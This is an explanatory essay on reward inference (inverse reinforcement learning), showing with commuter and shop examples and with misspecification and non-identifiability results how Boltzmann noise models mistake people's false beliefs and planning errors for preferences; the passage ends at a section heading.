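# When false beliefs and planning errors are treated as random noise in reward inference

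## How reward inference reads behaviour, and what it assumes about mistakes

Reward inference is the estimation of what a person wants from what that person does. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a goal and a machine learns by trial and error how to reach it; inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour. Economists developed much the same mathematics in the 1980s, in models of repeated choice known as dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is a route-preference model for Google Maps. Its builders fitted it to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

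Researchers infer a reward instead of simply copying behaviour because a reward carries over to new places. Knowing how a driver weighs time against hills still helps in another city, where a record of the driver's turns is useless. But people make mistakes, so any such method needs a rule for how desires lead to actions, including mistaken ones. The usual rule treats the mistakes as random.

### A trip to work

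Suppose a commuter can walk from home to the office in 30 minutes or catch a bus at the stop outside the door. On four mornings out of five, a bus is waiting and the ride takes 15 minutes. On the fifth, there is no bus, and the commuter can either wait for the next one and arrive after 35 minutes or walk and arrive after 30.

The situations in this story (at home, at the stop without a bus, on the bus, at the office) are states, and the things the commuter can do in each are actions. The dynamics T(s′|s,a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, heading for the stop leads to a bus ride with probability 0.8. The reward function r(s,a) gives each step a number, here minus one point per minute of travel. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, although over half an hour it can be set to 1. A policy gives the probability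 of each action in each state.

The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward the commuter can expect from that state on. Q(s,a) is the expected total if the commuter takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. At the stop without a bus, walking is better, so the value of that state is −30. Heading for the stop is therefore worth 0.8 × (−15) + 0.2 × (−30) = −18, against −30 for walking from home.

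Reward inference runs this calculation backwards. The observer sees the trips, knows how often the bus comes, and has to find r. Even a flawless demonstrator's behaviour would not determine r. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Real demonstrators add a further difficulty because their choices vary. A strictly optimal commuter who cared only about time would head for the stop every morning. If a commuter sometimes walks instead, no reward function makes all of those choices optimal unless it scores the two options exactly equal.

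### The Boltzmann model

The standard way out is to let the demonstrator choose worse actions sometimes, and much worse ones rarely:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s,a′))

This is the Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality. The sum runs over all actions available in the state, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At β = 0 the commuter is equally likely to choose either option. At β = 0.1 the commuter chooses the bus stop, which has a 12-point advantage, with a probability of 77 per cent, and at β = 0.5 with a probability above 99 per cent.

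The form is older than machine learning. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed as an axiom that the odds of picking one item over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. The Boltzmann model satisfies this axiom because the odds depend only on the gap between the two Q values. Ramachandran and Amir brought the form into reward inference in 2007, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their parameter α, which takes the place of β, represents the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. They justified the exponential by saying that it "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with", and offered no evidence that people err in this way.

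Ziebart and colleagues wanted to model the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and worried that recorded driving is "prone to noise and imperfect behavior". They also found a flaw in applying the Boltzmann model one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first street. The action-by-action model gives the separate route a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, only because of where the roads fork. Ziebart and colleagues instead assign probabilities to whole routes, so that equally good routes are equally likely.

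That version suited worlds where actions have certain outcomes. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended it to worlds with chance in them. Their method begins with features, which are countable properties of behaviour such as minutes on foot and minutes on the bus. It requires a policy whose expected feature totals equal those of the demonstrations. Many policies pass this test, and the method picks the one with the highest causal entropy: the one whose choices are as random as the totals allow, given only what the demonstrator could know at each step. Solving this constrained problem produces one multiplier per feature, and the multipliers act as the weights of a reward function. The resulting policy obeys the soft Bellman equations:

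Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s,a))

π(a|s) = exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s)))

The top line adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the state the action leads to. Ordinary planning sets V(s) to the largest Q in the state, but this model uses a "soft" maximum, which is higher than the largest Q when there are several options and approaches it as β grows. (Many papers set β to 1 and adjust the scale of the reward instead.) For the commuter at β = 0.1, the soft value of standing at the stop without a bus is about −25.3 instead of −30, and the probability of heading for the stop rises from 77 to 78 per cent. The two versions barely differ in a task this small, but they can differ more in long tasks with many branches, as they do for the taxi routes.

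Economists derive the same formulas in a third way, as Rawat and Rust explain. They assume that people always take the best action, but that part of the reward is invisible to the observer and varies from one occasion to the next. If the invisible part follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, with scale σ = 1/β, the soft Bellman equations follow exactly. On this reading, the commuter who walks on a Tuesday has made no mistake and may have walked because the weather was fine. The same equations can therefore describe error, a taste for variety or unseen reasons, and how well they fit the behaviour doesn't show which is right. The commuter holds no false belief on any of the three readings.

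### Fitting a reward to behaviour

Most algorithms fit the reward by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that when the reward is linear in the features, this is the same problem as the entropy maximisation above. The algorithm guesses the feature weights, solves the soft Bellman equations, computes the feature totals the resulting policy would produce, and compares them with the demonstrator's. If the real commuter spends more minutes on foot than the modelled one, the algorithm raises the weight on walking. It repeats these steps until the totals agree.

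Suppose the commuter gets an unknown bonus b for walking from home, and β is fixed at 0.1. If the observer sees the commuter walk on half of all mornings, the two options must be equally good, so b = 12, meaning the walk is worth twelve minutes of the commuter's time. If β is also unknown, the data no longer determine b and β separately, because the probability depends only on the product β(12 − b). A commuter who walks on a quarter of mornings could place no value on walking and have a β of about 0.09, or could value the walk at nearly eleven minutes and choose much more carefully, with β = 1.

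Bayesian inference keeps multiple possible rewards and assigns each a probability. Ramachandran and Amir start with a prior, the probability of each reward function before any behaviour is observed. They multiply it by the Boltzmann probability of the observed actions under that reward, then rescale to get a posterior distribution over rewards. They show why this is needed with a four-state problem in which at least three quite different rewards explain the same policy. The method takes a lot of computation, and Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that the Bayesian approach had worked only in fairly simple environments. The posterior also covers only uncertainty about rewards. The dynamics and the form of the demonstrator's errors are fixed, so the posterior does not widen to allow for a commuter who is wrong about the buses.

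The model won acceptance because it can fit the behaviour of imperfect demonstrators. Earlier algorithms looked for a reward under which the demonstrations beat every alternative by a margin, and there may be no such reward if the demonstrator makes mistakes. The Boltzmann model gives every action some probability, so it can still be fitted when some choices are odd. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that, among predictors that know the dynamics and the feature totals, theirs has the smallest worst-case prediction loss. Over 7,403 test trips, the 2008 model's predicted routes shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the routes the taxi drivers took, compared with 77.3 per cent for the action-by-action Boltzmann model and 72.4 per cent for the assumption that drivers take the fastest road.

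These early successes provide little evidence about how the methods handle systematic mistakes. The taxi study measured how well the model predicted routes, not whether its weights matched what the drivers cared about, and professional drivers know their roads. The imperfect demonstrations in the 2010 paper were simulated helicopter flights. The researchers made them by adding random noise to the actions of an optimal controller, which is the sort of error the model allows for. Ramachandran and Amir did simulate a short-sighted demonstrator, but it planned almost to the end of the task.

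### Where mistakes enter

A person can go wrong at several points between wanting something and doing it. The table lists four of them for the commuter, with the part of the equations each error would change.

| Where the mistake enters | Example | Part of the equations | What the Boltzmann model has there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about the current state | Has not heard that the stop is closed today | s | The true state |
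| Internal dynamics | Thinks a bus is waiting only one morning in five | T | The real dynamics |
| Plan | Looks only a few minutes ahead | The calculation of Q and V | A complete calculation with a constant discount |
| Carrying out the action | Means to take the bus but, deep in a phone call, walks past the stop | β | A number free to vary |

Only the slip in the last row has its own term in the model. Economists call the assumption about T "rational expectations", and Rawat and Rust note that methods which never write T down also make it, because they learn from the transitions that really occurred. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, instead hold that many human errors may be poor actions in the real world but close to the best ones under the dynamics the person believes in. They cite the finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when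 judging how objects will move.

The model cannot represent biased plans either, but for a different reason. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet some of them take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. With a constant discount factor γ, the preferred sum is the same today as on day 30, so no value of γ produces the reversal.

A low β can account for errors that vary in direction, whatever their cause, such as those of a commuter who overrates the buses one week and underrates them the next, but it can't account for errors that consistently favour the worse action. In a choice between two actions, if the model uses the true reward, no β of zero or more gives the worse action a probability above one half. If the commuter walks on most mornings because of a mistaken idea about the buses, the observer can fit this behaviour only by changing the reward, and so concludes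 that the commuter likes walking. Another year of observation makes the observer more confident in this conclusion but doesn't correct it.

A mistake of this sort is a systematic error, which recurs in the same direction because of a false belief or a biased plan and so does not average out. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The cause is the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. Taken at face value, the behaviour suggests that the student would rather lose sleep chasing a deadline than meet it. The noise model cannot correct this reading because it contains no information about the direction of the error. The student may have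 underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who knows about the planning fallacy would choose the first explanation, but that knowledge has to come from outside the model.

Assuming the wrong bias can do as much harm as treating mistakes as random noise. Shah and colleagues imagine an observer that attributes the student's missed deadline to an excessive preference for immediate rewards. The observer might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and try to help by deleting the draft so that the student can write it again.

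### How anyone could check

The true reward of a real person is not open to inspection, and this limits what any one kind of study can establish.

Theoretical results hold for every demonstrator who meets their stated conditions, but whether people meet those conditions is an empirical question. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) compares the policy the observer assumes with the policy the demonstrator follows, and proves results about how far a gap between them can shift the inferred reward. Other proofs concern which pairs of planner and reward an observer can distinguish from behaviour.

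In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true reward function, so the error in the inferred reward can be measured directly. But the researcher also chooses which mistakes the simulated user makes. Reddy and colleagues give a simulated user false beliefs about the dynamics of a small grid world, then recover the right reward by estimating those beliefs. This shows that the method works if people err in that way, but not how often they do.

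Researchers who study real people's mistakes can't directly observe what those people want, so they usually choose a task whose goal is known. Reddy and colleagues asked 12 participants to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. Because the goal is known, consistent steering errors are evidence of what players believe the controls do. Rawat and Rust apply the same reasoning outside the laboratory, to professional tennis. A server wants to win the game, so a pattern of poorly chosen serves can reveal mistaken beliefs about which serves win points. Both designs assume that the person is pursuing only the stated goal, which is easier to accept for a tennis professional than for a volunteer who may enjoy hovering the spacecraft. When people pursue goals of their own, researchers can still test whether an inferred reward predicts their next action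 or helps a machine to assist them. But an accurate prediction is weaker evidence for the inferred reward than it looks, because different preferences and beliefs can lead to the same behaviour. A commuter who likes walking and one who distrusts the buses may walk on the same mornings.

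## A worked example of a false belief read as a false preference

A choice between two shops shows how large this confusion can become. Shop F is far away and shop N is near. After allowing for distance, a shopper values a trip to F at 3 points if F is open and 0 if it is closed, and a trip to N, which never closes, at 1. The shopper chooses by the Boltzmann model with β = 2. F is open today, but because of an out-of-date notice, the shopper believes there is only a 10 per cent chance that it is.

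A single shopper who kept visiting F would soon learn that the notice was wrong. To get many choices without any learning, suppose the observer watches many shoppers with the same tastes, each of whom has read the notice and chooses once.

### The preference reverses

The shoppers act on the values they believe in, which are 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for F and 1 for N. The probability that a shopper chooses N is therefore

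P(N) = exp(2 × 1) / (exp(2 × 1) + exp(2 × 0.3)) ≈ 0.80

The observer knows that F is open and assumes that the shoppers know it too. The observer also knows β and the value of N, so the only unknown is v, the value of F. The best-fitting v makes the model's share for F equal to the observed share, which is just under 20 per cent (the logarithm is the natural one):

v = 1 + (1/2) log(0.198 / 0.802) = 0.3

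The observer has correctly measured the value people expect from the trip but mistaken it for the reward of the shop. An assistant that relied on this figure would send people to N, and they would lose 2 points a trip, although they would choose F about 98 per cent of the time if they knew it was open.

An observer who had read the notice could divide 0.3 by the believed chance of 0.1 and get the right answer, 3. But the result depends heavily on the observer's estimate of that belief. If the observer thought the shoppers gave F a 0.2 chance of being open, the inferred value would be 1.5, and at 0.05 it would be 6. At 0.3 it would be 1, and the shoppers would seem not to care which shop they went to.

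### Why more data do not help

With 10 choices, a typical 95 per cent interval for the value of F runs from about −0.5 to 1.1, so the observer cannot yet rule out a slight preference for F. With 100 choices the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.55, and with 10,000 from 0.28 to 0.32. The true value lies outside all three intervals. Each further choice multiplies the odds in favour of 0.3 over 3 by a geometric average of about 15.

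Econometricians have known the general result for decades. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that the estimate from a wrong model still converges to a well-defined limit, which may or may not be the quantity the researcher wanted. The limit is the parameter whose predictions come closest to the real frequencies. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence:

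D(g‖f) = Σₓ g(x) log(g(x) / f(x))

In this formula, g(x) is the real probability of outcome x and f(x) is the model's. The divergence is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive the limit. As observations accumulate, the average log-likelihood of a parameter approaches the expected value of log f(x), which equals the expected value of log g(x) minus D(g‖f). The parameter doesn't affect log g(x), so the parameter with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest divergence. The estimates cluster more tightly around that parameter as the data grows, whether or not it is the true one.

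Bayesian observers do no better. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves the matching result, that the posterior concentrates near whichever points allowed by the prior have the smallest divergence. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains that an interval meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time can then contain it at a rate arbitrarily far from 95 per cent. For the shoppers, with 100 choices, the rate is practically zero.

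The shop example is an extreme case of this result, because the smallest divergence is zero. With v = 0.3 the model reproduces the real share exactly, and the observer is wrong only about what v means, so a check of the model's fit would find nothing wrong. White proposed tests that compare two ways of computing the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine an estimate. One uses the variance of the likelihood's slope and the other uses the likelihood's curvature, and the two agree when the model is right. Here both also give the same value, β²p(1 − p) per choice, where p is F's share, so a test that compares them would not detect the error.

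### When some choices rest on true beliefs

Now suppose that someone corrects the notice, and the observer watches an equal number of shoppers who have read the new version. They compare 3 with 1 and choose F about 98 per cent of the time. If the observer pools the two groups, F's share is about 59 per cent. With β still fixed at 2, the inferred gap between F and N is

(1/2) log(0.59 / 0.41) ≈ 0.18

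The true gap is 2. The observer now has the right order of preference but less than a tenth of its strength, which can still lead to bad decisions. An assistant using this estimate would recommend F, but would switch to N as soon as going to F carried an extra penalty of 0.2 points, even though the shoppers would be better off going to F with any extra penalty below 2.

An observer who already knows the true rewards can fit β instead. The data fix the product of β and the gap at about 0.36, so with a gap of 2 the estimate is β ≈ 0.18. The estimates of β and the gap coincide only because the true values are both 2. This observer wrongly concludes that the shoppers choose almost at random, when they all have a β of 2 and half of them have read an inaccurate notice.

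The equal split was an arbitrary choice. The table shows what happens as the proportion of misinformed shoppers changes.

| Choices made under the false belief | F's share of all choices | Inferred value of F, with β fixed at 2 | Inferred β, with F fixed at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.12 | 1.12 |
| 25% | 79% | 1.65 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 59% | 1.18 | 0.18 |
| 75% | 39% | 0.78 | 0 |
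| 100% | 20% | 0.30 | 0 |

When misinformed shoppers make only one choice in ten, the inferred gap falls from 2 to 1.12. A gap of 2 implies that shoppers choose F 98 per cent of the time, so under the model, even a few more choices against F can be explained only by a much weaker preference or much more noise. The inferred order of preference reverses when misinformed shoppers make more than about 61 per cent of the choices, because F's share then drops below one half. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding general condition, drawn from earlier theoretical work: with enough data, the Boltzmann assumption leads to the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes the optimal action most often.

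The shrinking β resembles a standard result in regression, where error in measuring a variable biases its slope toward zero. *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025) starts from this result. β is also a slope, since it gives the change in the log-odds of a choice for each point of difference in value. The observer enters a difference of 2 for every shopper, but the misinformed ones are responding to a difference of −0.7. The analogy is imperfect because random measurement error only flattens a slope, while a false belief that always points the same way can reverse its sign. For the misinformed shoppers alone, the best-fitting β would be −0.7 if the model allowed negative values.

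An observer can do better if people learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a demonstrator who follows the Boltzmann model but uses estimated rewards. These estimates approach the true rewards, so their total error grows more slowly than the number of choices. The observer finds the reward whose Boltzmann probabilities match the frequencies of all the choices so far. They prove that the average error of this simple method shrinks toward zero if the observer knows the demonstrator's β and the rewards sum to a fixed total.

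The early mistakes distort the estimate for a long time, however. If a single shopper believes the old notice for 50 trips and then learns the truth, the pooled estimate of the gap is 0.18 after 100 trips, 1.12 after 500 and only 1.82 after 5,000. The estimate never recovers if new shoppers who believe the old notice keep arriving in the same proportion. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider an observer who doesn't assume Boltzmann choices and knows only that the learner's average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero. They show that this observer can still identify the best action, but no algorithm can guarantee to find out how much better it is.

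### The same reversal from a planning error

A biased plan can produce the same kind of mistake without a false belief. Suppose everyone knows that F is open, but F sells ingredients and N sells ready meals, so the reward from F arrives two steps later. With the right discount factor, 0.95, F is worth 0.95² × 3 ≈ 2.71 at the moment of choice, and the shoppers would choose it 97 per cent of the time. But they use 0.5, so F seems to be worth 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, less than N, and they choose it only 38 per cent of the time.

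An observer who assumes that the shoppers discount correctly solves 0.95² × v = 0.75 and gets v ≈ 0.83. The observer again concludes that people prefer N. More data would again narrow the interval around this answer, because the model can match a share of 38 per cent exactly.

Calling a discount factor of 0.5 an error is harder to justify. Anyone can check the notice by going to F and trying the door, but no similar check can show what a person's discount factor should be. A shopper who used 0.5 and stood by it on reflection would be impatient, not mistaken. The inferred value of 0.83 would be wrong in either case, since the shopper values what F sells at 3. But an assistant that knew the discount factor would still have to decide whether to plan with it or correct it.

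### An early statement of the problem

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman begin their 2016 paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by warning against treating systematic deviations as unstructured error. Their method infers beliefs and biases together with preferences. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans gave a broader account in their 2017 essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that an observer can be wrong about which actions a person can take, what the person knows, or how far ahead the person plans, and that each mistake can distort the inferred values.

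In one of their examples, which is much like the shop case, someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person has full knowledge concludes that they wanted something else, such as a walk. In another example, someone takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. They may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects.

In their simulation of procrastination, the standard observer explains Alice's delay first as a low reward and then as noise. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work loses her 1 point on any day, finishing brings an unknown reward R, and finishing early is slightly better. A rational agent would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice waits until the last possible day. The observer assumes that she is optimal apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise,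 and estimates R and the noise together. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean that Alice doesn't care enough about the task to do it. When she does the task on the last day, the estimate of R jumps back almost to where it began, because the observer now attributes the whole sequence to a high level of noise.

Steinhardt and Evans compare this with an observer that allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give disproportionate weight to the near future. That observer never becomes confident that Alice does not care. The comparison simulates one person with one bias, and the second observer's model includes that bias. It does show that estimating the noise does not protect an observer from getting the reward wrong. The first observer was wrong about the reward for most of the nine days, and it raised its noise estimate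 only when Alice did something that the wrong reward could not explain.

Steinhardt set out the statistical background a month earlier in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* (2017). He distinguishes misspecification from overfitting, which happens when a model is too complex for the amount of data and can be fixed with more data. He imagines an economist who infers what drinks people like from what they buy, without a record of the weather. People want cold drinks on warm days, so their purchases vary in a way the model cannot explain. The estimated values of the drinks may then move closer together, so that noise can account for the switching. The pooled shop data produce the same effect, with the notice in place of the weather.

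A reader's comment below that post objects that a capable learner would try other models until it found one that fitted. That would work for Steinhardt's illustration, a straight line fitted to a curve, where the misfit is visible. It would not help an observer who had seen only the shoppers with the old notice, because the wrong model already fits their choices perfectly.

Even when a better explanation predicts more accurately, the advantage can be tiny. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who understands the goal could get all 100 right, but small errors in a complicated model of the plan could push its accuracy below 99 per cent. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to object that the details of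 how someone works would reveal the goal. But they point out that in language modelling, up to 2017, models that treated text as a sequence of words had predicted it better than models built on grammatical trees. The simple explanation fails when the situation changes. If a short cut to the goal appears, for example, the first observer will still expect the person to carry on with the boring work.

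### Which part of the model absorbs the error, and what would expose it

Whether an error distorts the inferred values or β depends partly on how regular the error is and partly on what other evidence has already fixed. Suppose the observer also sees the shoppers choose between N and a kiosk worth 0, both plainly open. They choose N 88 per cent of the time, which fixes β at 2, so the false belief about F can distort only the inferred value of F. The inferred preference reverses if everyone is misinformed and shrinks if half are. In a task with known rewards, the values are fixed, so the error lowers β instead, as it can in experiments that fit β to biased demonstrators. If people choose the worse option more than half the time, no β fits, which is useful because the observer can see the misfit.

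The kiosk would also show whether the observer had wrongly attributed the shopper's choices to randomness. A shopper with a β of 0.18 would choose N over the kiosk only about 55 per cent of the time. Boltzmann noise should affect all choices with similar stakes equally. If people choose carefully except where one particular fact matters, either they or the observer probably have that fact wrong.

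The most direct evidence comes from recording what people had been told. Misinformed shoppers choose F 20 per cent of the time and informed ones 98 per cent. The pooled model predicts 59 per cent for both, which is 39 percentage points too high for the misinformed and 39 too low for the informed. Econometricians have formal tests for this pattern, which check whether a model's errors average zero within groups that share some recorded circumstance. Newey (1985), in *Maximum Likelihood Specification Testing and Conditional Moment Tests*, found such tests particularly useful when the data include variables from outside the model, as the version of the notice would be here.

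Without a record of the notices, repeated choices give weaker evidence. If each shopper chose ten times without learning anything, some would visit F about two times and others about ten, whereas under the pooled model, most would visit about six times. The observer would know that there were two kinds of shopper. But two groups with different tastes would produce the same pattern, so it does not show that the shoppers differ in their beliefs.

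To test for the planning error, we can vary the delay before F's reward. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 would infer that F is worth 3 when the reward comes at once, 1.58 after one step, 0.83 after two and 0.44 after three. The shop has not changed, so the falling estimates suggest that the shoppers discount more steeply than the observer assumes. The test can't show whether they do so by mistake or by choice.

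An agent's changes of course can help answer that question. In one case that Evans and colleagues examine, an agent takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. The route is inefficient whichever place the agent preferred, since another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to the start. Either an unforeseen temptation or a high level of noise could explain the detour. If the observer sees two trips end at the doughnut shop and one at the café, a model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat one of the trips as noise, so it attributes part of the agent's bias to the reward and part to randomness.

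All these checks need a situation in which the belief, the delay or the temptation changes but the person's tastes do not. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that even unlimited variation of this kind would settle every case. They describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the health risks or expects to relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in many imagined circumstances. People who reject it rely on what they know about addiction, which Steinhardt and Evans see no easy way to turn into a formal assumption.

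## Proofs that behaviour alone cannot separate planner from reward

In 2015, two years before Steinhardt and Evans described Bob, Paul Christiano raised the same doubt in a more general form in the post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

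Learning algorithms normally improve by predicting better, but the table leaves nothing to predict. An observer that relies on perfect prediction alone can only imitate the person. To do better than the person, it needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In Christiano's words, this error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Christiano thought simple error models might be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Brain science might not help either, because the most principled answer to what the brain optimises is probably reproductive success, which is not what the observer is trying to infer.

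Three years later, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) formally proved part of this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer similar advantages. The observer knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's whole policy π, so it would learn nothing more by watching longer. The policy is deterministic, meaning it picks one action in each state, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It includes everything that affects how the demonstrator acts on its reward function, such as false beliefs and short-sightedness. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the observed policy if p(R) = π, and a compatible pair is called a decomposition of the policy.

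Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The observed policy alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

A Bayesian observer meets the same obstacle. The probability of the behaviour under a reward function R is

P(π|R) = Σₚ P(π|R,p) P(p)

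where the sum runs over planners. It has no value until the observer supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. The Boltzmann model supplies it by giving all the probability to one kind of planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see here an instance of David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone.

The shops from the previous section can illustrate the rival decompositions. In one state the shopper has read the old notice, and in the other the corrected one. F is open in both. The shopper always takes the option that seems better, so they go to N after reading the old notice and to F after reading the corrected one. We divide the earlier values by 3 to keep rewards within the limits, so F is worth 1 and N is worth 1/3.

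Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" planner-reward pairs that fit any policy. The indifferent planner ignores the reward, so the reward can be zero everywhere. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward function gives 1 point to whatever the demonstrator did and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function is the negative of the greedy planner's.

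Reversing both halves of the intended decomposition gives another planner-reward pair. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R then gives p(R), because the two reversals cancel. For the shopper, this pair would mean that they dislike F more than N and always pick what seems worse.

| Decomposition | How the planner chooses | Rewards of F and N, old notice | Rewards of F and N, new notice | What an assistant maximising this reward picks |
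|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Believes the notice and takes the higher expected reward | 1 and 1/3 | 1 and 1/3 | F every time |
| Indifferent | Goes to N after the old notice and F after the new one, whatever the reward | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Either shop |
| Greedy | Takes the higher immediate reward | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | N after the old notice, F after the new one |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the lower immediate reward | 0 and −1 | −1 and 0 | F after the old notice, N after the new one |
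| Sign-flipped | Believes the notice and takes the lower expected reward | −1 and −1/3 | −1 and −1/3 | N every time |

All five decompositions produce the same trips. An assistant that adopted the greedy pair would copy the shopper's trips, including the wasted ones to N. One that adopted the sign-flipped pair would send people to N even after they had read the corrected notice, which is worse than having no assistant.

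To measure how much such an assistant could lose, define the regret of a policy as the value it gives up:

Reg(π,R) = Vmax(R) − V(π,R)

Here Vmax(R) is the most that any policy can earn under R from the starting state, and V(π,R) is what π earns. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a related problem, in which a machine sees a corrupted version of its reward. Whatever policy π the assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the greatest regret possible:

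max over R of Reg(π,R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′,R)

The sign flip is enough to prove this. Suppose the reward function R and the policy π′ together have the greatest regret, M, so that the best policy under R earns M more than π′. The assistant's policy then either has regret of at least M/2 under R or earns over M/2 more than π′. In the second case, changing the reward to −R reverses the difference, so π′ earns over M/2 more than the assistant's policy, whose regret under −R is therefore also above M/2.

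For a single choice between two shops, the greatest possible regret is 2, when one shop is worth 1 and the other −1. An assistant that tossed a coin would never have an expected regret above 1, so no higher bound could hold in general. But the bound concerns the worst reward function, which may be very unlikely. An assistant also has a safe option that the bound does not reflect. It can copy the demonstrator and lose only what the demonstrator was already losing. The theorem is a problem for assistants that try to improve on the demonstrator's choices, which is the reason for inferring a reward.

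### Why more environments do not help

Reward inference already had an ambiguity problem, but a milder one. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change which policy is best, so this kind of ambiguity is harmless. A less harmless kind remains even if the observer knows the dynamics and the discount factor, and the demonstrator follows the soft Bellman equations exactly. For any function h that gives a number to each state, the reward

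r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

leads to the same policy as r. The added terms pay the demonstrator in advance for reaching a state and take the payment back in that state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the proof that this is the full extent of the ambiguity: behaviour identifies the reward up to some such h.

The commuter from the first section illustrates both the ambiguity and how to resolve it. Suppose the observer knows β but doesn't know two of the rewards, x points for setting off for the stop and y points for finding no bus there. A bus is waiting on four mornings out of five, and the observer correctly infers from the commuter's choices that the stop has a 12-point advantage over walking. From this the observer can conclude only that x + 0.2y = 0. The true values are both zero, but x = 2 and y = −10 would fit just as well.

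Now the bus company cuts its service, so a bus is waiting on only half of all mornings. The true advantage of the stop falls to 7.5 points. If the commuter knows about the cuts, the new choices imply that x + 0.5y = 0, and only x = y = 0 satisfies both equations. Rawat and Rust cite Cao and colleagues (2021), who proved more generally that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identify the reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the practical question of which environments an observer should choose when every demonstration is hard to obtain.

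The second environment helps identify the true reward only if the commuter knows about the cuts. A commuter who hasn't heard about them still expects a bus on four mornings out of five, so the choices still show an advantage of 12 points. The observer now has x + 0.5y = 4.5, and the two equations have a single solution, x = −3 and y = 15, which is wrong. Under this reward, a morning without a bus is worth −30 + 15 = −15, the same as a bus ride, so the observer concludes that the commuter doesn't care whether a bus comes.

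Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat irrationality as a separate source of ambiguity, which watching the demonstrator in more environments need not resolve. In their framework, another environment only adds states to the policy, and the observer can always find a planner that matches the demonstrator's behaviour in those states too.

### Whether simplicity can choose the right pair

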